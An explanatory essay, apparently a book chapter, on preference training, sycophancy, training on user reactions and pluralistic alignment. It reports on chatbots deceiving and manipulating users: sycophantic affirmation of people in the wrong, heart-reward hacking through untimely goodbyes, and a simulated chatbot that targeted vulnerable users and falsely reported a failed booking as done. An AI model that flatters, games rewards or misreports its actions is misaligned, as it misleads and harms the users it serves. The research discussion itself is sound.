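*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) proposes asking annotators what is wrong with a reply instead of which reply is better. It argues that "better" combines accuracy with tone, detail and other qualities, so annotators can mistake agreement for quality, whereas they can check separately for errors such as false statements. The paper reports no experiments. It cites Sharma's study as evidence that Claude, which learned partly from written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. The study is poor support for that claim, because Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes and GPT-4 was the assistant least swayed by users' suggested answers.

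Asking annotators what is wrong with a reply works only if they can tell, and Hosking's annotators often couldn't. It could also make a chatbot overcautious, as Bai's comparisons of harmful replies did. Quan Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still need positive preferences. The question still seems worth trying as a way to collect better evidence about accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers check how often the preferred reply agrees with a user who is wrong, and rebalance the comparisons before training. They also suggest withholding a user's profile from the chatbot, or summarising it differently, when a request calls for a factual correction. The grievances in the tenant's profile, for instance, are irrelevant to the law on deposits.

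### People who like the approval

These remedies could make a chatbot less popular. In the most detailed study of how social sycophancy affects people, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models' answers to 3,027 personal questions with human answers from advice columnists and highly rated Reddit posts. They write in their summary that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. Among replies that took a clear position, people approved 39% of the time, while the models approved 77% to 94% of the time. The models averaged about 87%, more than double the human rate.

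Most replies took no clear position, and the main figures exclude them. Across all the replies in the preprint's table, about 12% of people's replies explicitly approved, compared with 11% to 40% of the models' replies. Most models still approved more often than people did, but the difference in practice is smaller than in the main figures.

The models also often sided with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The result held when paid crowd workers judged the posts instead of Reddit's voters, who are not an ideal standard of morality. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models approved in 47% of the replies that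 took a position, though this varied from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one of those positions. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got approval and people who got disapproval in the first and third experiments.

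| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People who received approval from the model became more confident in themselves and less willing to repair the relationship, and they liked the model more. A friendlier tone with the same content did not change how they judged the dispute. Believing that a person had written the reply did not change it either, although participants trusted a human adviser more. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why approval had these effects.

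The experiments compared approval with disapproval and did not test balanced advice. The disapproving version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made amends or came back to the chatbot.

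Participants didn't necessarily recognise the approval as flattery. In the live experiment, they described the approving model as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three other experiments in which people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. An annotator or user with that impression could reward sycophancy while trying to reward honesty.

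People are also more inclined to return to a chatbot that approves of them, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will reduce this approval. They want developers to train for longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model's release.

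## Training on the reactions of live users

Training a chatbot on users' reactions partly rewards it for expressing approval, because people like to be approved of. Developers can still learn things from reactions that they can't learn from annotators, but a lot depends on which reactions they use. Complaints are a fairly good guide to a chatbot's faults, while rewarding hearts and thumbs-up seems mainly to make chatbots more cheerful and agreeable.

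### The case for user signals

Unlike most annotators, users know what they wanted and are affected by a bad answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of its chatbot's users. They propose training on user signals, such as an emoji, a thumbs-up, a follow-up message or a return visit the next day. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that this feedback is free for the developer and could help a chatbot adapt to individuals. Training on such feedback also suits a company that wants people to use its product more.

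Reactions are harder to learn from than comparisons. Most users never react, and those who do are responding to one reply, with no alternative beside it. Developers therefore can't use the Bradley-Terry loss. They train a model to predict whether a reply will get the reaction:

$$
L=-\big[s\log p(x,y)+(1-s)\log\big(1-p(x,y)\big)\big]
$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that reply $y$ in conversation $x$ gets the reaction, and $s$ is 1 if the reply got it and 0 if it didn't. This means $s$ is 0 for a contented user who does nothing, just as it is for an annoyed one.

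Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single replies instead of pairs. They took Anthropic's comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it as chosen or rejected. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on pairs. But an annotator had deliberately judged every reply in that test, whereas a live user's silence is hard to interpret.

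### Hearts on Meta AI

People who use Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, after raising the share with hearts to 10%. The model scored a reply that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also closely tracked the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95.

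The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), both learned from annotators. The versions differed in the weight given to the reward for predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

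| | No heart reward | Low weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in hearts | None | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the share of replies with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, or one extra heart for about every 3,600 replies. With every version, more than 99.8% of replies got no heart, and the test can't show what those users thought. The increase is probably real. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for the high weight, but only from about 1% to 19% for the low one. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the intervals should probably be wider.

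Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the low weight and 16% at the high one. The score comes from the helpfulness reward model, not from live users. Percentage changes in it are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the drop of 0.07 at the low weight implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52% of the time, and the drop of 0.25 at the high weight implies about 56%. If the reward model is right, the chatbot became slightly less helpful at the low weight and noticeably less helpful at the high one.

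In exchange, users mostly got a change of tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. The researchers relied on the safety reward to counter this.

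The chatbot also learned to say goodbye at the wrong time. People often add a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot answered that it had been nice chatting. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

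This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would have raised hearts by only about 2%. The cheerful tone probably caused most of the remaining increase. Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes by lowering the weight, and suggest that a later version could count predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

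### Hearts, return visits and benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on day one. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 40% of users would otherwise have returned, 8% higher odds would make that about 42%.

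Ten percentage points is 100 times the average of 0.1%, and the A/B test raised hearts by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts directly caused people to return, the same relationship would imply only about 0.02% higher odds of returning. There is also little reason to think hearts have that effect. People who already like the chatbot, or chatting in general, are more likely both to add a heart and to come back, and making the replies more cheerful doesn't give other users those preferences.

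A return visit isn't evidence of benefit either. The tenant may come back because the first answer was useful, or because it was wrong and the landlord still has the deposit. In research with OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab found that extended daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with worse wellbeing. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more. But if heavy use can accompany either good or bad outcomes, a developer can't tell from usage whether the chatbot is helping.

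Another team at Meta made engagement its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users engaged with them. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

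Nie and colleagues also built models to predict user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They concluded that these were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above clarifying questions. It also gave high scores to farewells and flattery, as Meta's heart model did. Some kinds of conversation drew far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply. The team used the predictions only to help choose which replies the next version would be trained to imitate.

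### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' reactions to the training of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and had to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

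Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company weighed a few testers' unease against the good results and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. In a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that it told someone who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday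 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the restored version had faults too.

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so it was likely to do well on a test that counted those ratings, which helps explain the favourable result. Ziegler and colleagues had met the same problem in 2019, when the same annotators trained and tested their summarising models.

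It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without that reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Writing from outside the company, Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, interprets the episode as fairly ordinary over-optimisation of a reward that was too easy to raise. These accounts all point to the thumbs reward, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

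The accounts differ more on what people inside OpenAI knew and wanted. The company says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Lambert thinks it was an honest mistake and says that people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies aren't thinking about retention. But four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the winning version stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. Both can be true, because a company that picks the version people return to most is optimising for return visits even if nobody who trained the model had that in mind.

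OpenAI then changed its rules for releases. It said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase for volunteers and announce even subtle updates. These changes give more weight to testers' judgment, which had been right in April. But testers can also be wrong, so the company will sometimes hold back a model that users would have liked.

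An A/B test can also miss serious harm to a small group, because it measures averages. Williams and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In therapy-style conversations, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. In another test, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Adding safety training or filtering the data with an AI judge helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

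Vulnerable users were easier to identify in the simulation than they would be in real life, because the researchers put hints in these users' background descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The simulation is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can single people out, but only weak evidence of how often that would happen.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

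On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer, and that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described work or creative projects that depended on it. Many complaints were about the loss of choice itself. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

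Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said this feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. After adding those controls, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day by then.

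The second withdrawal drew more protest than the first, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Small (2026) reports a petition with over 21,000 signatures. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and had a language model sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 31% its manner or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Posts could give two reasons.

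Neither the protests nor the 0.1% shows what most users wanted. The posts come from people who cared enough to write them, on average about ten times each. The 0.1% covers only people who deliberately picked an old model over the default, though it could still mean several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. Users' attachment to the model isn't clear evidence that it benefited them either. Some people described real help with their work or their lives, but according to Small, several lawsuits over deaths name the same model. OpenAI removed one version of GPT-4o in April partly because users objected to its flattery, then restored GPT-4o in August because users missed its warmth, without having measured in either case whether people were better off.

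### Learning from what users write

Users' messages contain more detail than their emoji. If the tenant writes, "That deadline is wrong, my city gives landlords 30 days," the developer learns that the reply was wrong and what the mistake was. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% gave no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17% gave negative feedback and 1% gave positive feedback.

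These shares depend on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. They counted a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treated a relevant follow-up question as a mildly good sign. If the tenant asks, "And what if my landlord ignores the letter?", the first method could count the question as negative feedback and the second as mildly positive.

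Praise is rarer and can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the chatbot for going along with improper requests. This was clearest in LMSYS, a dataset from the Chatbot Arena website, where some users praised a model to encourage it while trying to get round its safeguards. In WildChat, the requests that drew praise were also the best written, so praise there may more often have meant a good answer to a demanding question. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before complaints than before praise, so most complaints were about poor answers.

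Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o mini write a new answer to the original request, either with or without seeing the complaint. They tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original replies, making praised replies more likely and those that drew complaints less likely. The table gives results for the WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

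| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna, Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09, 3.09 | 26.0, −19.0 |
| Directly on praise and complaints | 6.15, 5.08 | 24.3, 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38, 5.77 | 28.0, 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86, 6.32 | 23.4, 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model. Showing that model the complaint helped further on the short questions but hurt on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow them less closely. The software's frequent misclassification of feedback may also have contributed to the weak results. Its positive, negative and neutral labels matched the researchers' own only 55% of the time.

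Peng and colleagues had better results with a different approach. They sorted users' messages into levels of satisfaction and discarded those without clear feedback, instead of counting silence as a bad sign as the heart model did. This left 186,000 replies at four levels: rejected outright (1), corrected (2), followed by an engaged response (3) and explicitly praised (4). The reward model learned to estimate the probability that a reply belongs above each level, and its score is

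$$
R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(\text{level}>k\mid x)
$$

where $x$ is the conversation together with the reply. If the model gives a reply a 90% chance of being above level 1, 60% of being above level 2 and 10% of being above level 3, its score is 2.6. A score therefore has a meaning of its own, so developers can compare replies to different requests, which Bradley-Terry scores don't reliably allow.

This 8-billion-parameter reward model did better than seven or eight conventional ones, some much larger, at choosing correct answers over merely well-presented ones. On the hardest version of one such test, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. On RewardBench, a general test, it scored 86.0%, which was lower than most of the others and well below the best score of 95.1%. For the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many people produced a better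 reward model, which supports the argument for learning from users instead of a small team of annotators.

Peng and colleagues also used the reward model in training. It chose the best and worst of eight fresh replies to each request, and they trained a small Llama 3.1 model on these pairs with DPO. The Llama model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model chose the pairs. The largest gains were in chat, but mathematics improved as well. These results are compatible with Liu's, because Liu and colleagues trained on answers to old requests, whereas Peng's reward model could score the replies the chatbot was producing during training. When Peng and colleagues chose from replies written before training began, the average rose only to 58.6.

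Their results also show that developers who train on complaints have to decide which ones are fair. Some users had complained because a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model, the corrections raised the rate of preferring a justified refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also lowered the rate of preferring a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

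## Users who want different things

Users can reasonably disagree about a reply. One tenant may want every step for recovering a deposit, while another wants two sentences. Ordinary RLHF uses the same reward model for both, and that model receives the request and the reply but no information about who is asking.

### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

Suppose 60% of people prefer a detailed reply, A, and 40% prefer a short one, B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model fits these choices with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then gives

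$$
\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

If the reference model gives the two replies equally often and beta is 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows how this share depends on beta and on the reference model.

| How often the reference model gives A | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.25 | Beta = 0.1 |
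|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 37% |

This happens even when the data has no errors and the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. A million more comparisons would only confirm the 60%. The objective rewards a high average score, and A has the higher score whoever is asking, so strong optimisation moves nearly all the probability to A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case, in which the minority's preference all but disappears, preference collapse, and shows that a perfect reward model doesn't prevent it. The policy matches people's preferences only in special cases, such as when beta is 1 and the reference model favours no reply over another. Real reference models have strong biases. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to the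 same request from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the model often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, possibly because longer replies have much lower probabilities.

If the developer knows nothing about the person asking, giving nearly everyone reply A is defensible, because about 60% of people then get the reply they prefer. Mixing the replies 60–40 would satisfy only 52%, because many people would get the wrong one by chance. But giving nearly everyone A may fail the same people every time, such as someone who likes short replies and gets a long one on almost every request.

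### What people ask for

Most comparison datasets don't record enough about the annotators to reveal such patterns, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, described themselves in a survey and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They then talked to chatbots about anything they liked, about their values and about controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they rated replies from up to four of 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

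No model was most people's favourite. Among participants in the United States, the most popular one won 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four models.

The researchers also simulated small panels picking one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model, and panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that served other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but suited non-white people worse. InstructGPT's team of about 40 annotators was smaller than those panels of 100, although its members judged individual replies instead of choosing a finished model.

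Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants had written. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants. Fewer than a quarter requested any other single value, including kindness or support (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, others wanted expert consensus with sources, and a few wanted knowledge that is unpopular or politically incorrect. A reply that reports the expert consensus could please those who asked for it and annoy those who wanted unpopular knowledge.

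Participants disagreed about two subjects. About 15% mentioned human-like behaviour, of whom 57% wanted it and 33% did not. One participant hoped the AI would "create the illusion that it can empathize", while another found the idea creepy. About 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will say or do. Of that group, 65% supported guardrails and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Many people also attached conditions to their wishes, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two replies can't record.

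These percentages are rough. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so they mentioned whatever came to mind first. Someone who left out politeness may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that RLHF flattens these differences, but they didn't test a reward model. Their study shows how much disagreement a reward model would have to represent, but not how badly current ones represent it.

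Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries but more languages. It contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the dataset, also reports a survey of 15,000 people in the same countries. For everyday requests, participants chose among replies that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. When 21 chatbots answered the same requests in English, their replies were nearly all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants' preference scores fell within the range of the chatbots' replies. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, so the other 59% didn't necessarily dislike those replies.

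The narrow range matters for training because annotators can choose only among the replies they see. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. Asking for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then trained models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on ordinary sets of replies expressed it little better than the originals, while those trained on the more varied sets won about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the models could learn these preferences but did not test whether people liked the outcome.

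### Whose opinions models reflect

Standard preference data has the same lack of contrast on political questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and tested them on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Instruction tuning set most of the models' positions, often very early. When they tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, whose replies come from an OpenAI chatbot, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Tuning the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset, raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points.

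Later preference training usually changed a model's positions less, because the preferred and rejected replies tended to take the same position. There were exceptions, including one method that raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Preference training could also change a model's positions when the researchers made pairs of replies that clearly differed in values. A developer who recruits a more representative panel may therefore change little if the example replies and the choices offered to the panel stay the same.

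Reward models also reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven openly available reward models score the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding instructions to favour a particular group's views did not overcome the biases.

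The ranking may partly reflect the method. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, their probabilities are nearly equal, so the model resembles whichever groups are most divided. The result is better evidence that these reward models share a bias than that they score Southerners' opinions higher.

### Keeping both preferences in the model

One remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The developer could then distinguish a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate, and train the chatbot to ask the user before giving the second kind. This requires no information about the user, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it therefore can't adapt the chatbot to an individual.

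Xiao and colleagues change the objective instead. They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy is

$$
\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}
$$

In the example, this gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, whatever the reference model preferred. Their first attempt made one small model produce gibberish, because meaningless strings of tokens vastly outnumber sensible replies. They fixed this by applying the new term only to replies that the reference model was reasonably likely to produce. The gap between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's was then 29–41% smaller than with ordinary RLHF. The method was designed to reduce this gap, and people did not judge whether the replies were better.

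Matching people's preferences in this way suits contested questions, where a minority view is worth hearing. It works much less well for deciding reply length, because the tenant who wants two sentences would still get the long version 60% of the time.

### Voting rules

Combining annotators' preferences is like holding an election in which the replies are the candidates, and ordinary RLHF already uses a voting rule. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that, without a limit on drift, RLHF picks the same winner as the Borda count, which ranks candidates by the share of comparisons they win. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that DPO also implicitly uses the Borda count, so the outcome depends on which other replies the developer includes.

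Suppose 60% of people rank a detailed reply first, a short reply second and a one-line reply last. The other 40% rank the short reply first, the one-line reply second and the detailed reply last. If annotators compare only the detailed and short replies, the detailed reply wins 60% of the time. If the one-line reply is added and every pair is compared equally often, the detailed reply still wins 60% of its comparisons. But the short reply wins 40% against the detailed reply and 100% against the one-line reply, an average of 70%. The short reply now gets the highest score, even though people's preferences are the same.

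An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a direct vote. In this example it chooses the detailed reply with or without the third option, which is more consistent but doesn't help the 40%.

Votes are also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Suppose a 60% majority value the detailed reply at 1 and the short one at 0.9, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. The short reply has a higher average value, 0.94 compared with 0.60, but the detailed reply wins if everyone votes for their favourite.

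Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They call the ratio between the best achievable average value and the value a method actually achieves its distortion. If each person supplies one comparison, and all users get the same policy, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$
\frac{s}{2}\times\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}
$$

Here $s$ describes how reliably people choose the reply they value more. The paper calls it beta, but it is unrelated to the penalty for drift. If $s$ is 1, a person chooses a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. If $s$ is 5, the person does so 99% of the time, and the limit is about 2.5. Less consistent choices are more informative because people are least consistent when they care least, so the totals partly reflect how strongly people prefer one reply.

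Nash learning achieves this limit. When $s$ is large, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when the policy must stay close to a reference model. These guarantees cover only the worst case, so a developer can't use them to predict which method will do better on a particular request. In the three-reply example, Nash learning picks the detailed reply, while the Borda count picks the short one, which has the higher average value.

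### Groups and individuals

The limit applies when everyone gets the same policy. A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different replies to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that may overlap, such as older users and users who write in French. The method needs only one comparison from each person. It is meant to give members of every group replies they like at least as much as any fixed mix of replies.

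The researchers tested the new method on people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning, members of the worst-served group would have got 28% more value from the best fixed choice for their group than from what they received, compared with 8% more with the new method. The researchers could check the results against people's actual ratings, but choosing coffee is much simpler than conversation. The method also needs groups that help predict what people like. Without them, its worst-case guarantee is no better than that of Nash learning.

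Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, and three separate ones predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. However, the single model did worse than guessing, which suggests that its low accuracy was partly due to its simplicity. Each group had 20 raters, so the experiment is a poor test of the claim that majorities crowd out minorities. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the separate reward models.

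The best test of personalized training so far, *PRISM-X*, used real people. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 from 52 countries took part. Each talked to four versions of a Llama chatbot without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. Another had also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings. A third was given a written description of the participant.

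| Version | Chosen as best first reply | Rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 22.0% | |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Personalized training added about 1.5 points out of 100, and participants said they would pay about 10 cents more a week for it. The gain may be small because PRISM has so little data on each person, with a median of 19 comparisons. Community Alignment has 67, which should make it more useful for personalizing models. Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason. If people keep raising the same subjects, a model trained on everyone may already learn what the people who raise each subject tend to like.

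Written descriptions did worse than no personalisation. Descriptions based only on facts such as age and employment got an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for those that also summarised the person's past preferences. The descriptions led to shorter replies, which explains much of the penalty, and larger commercial models may use such information better. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using people's demographic group to guess what they want.

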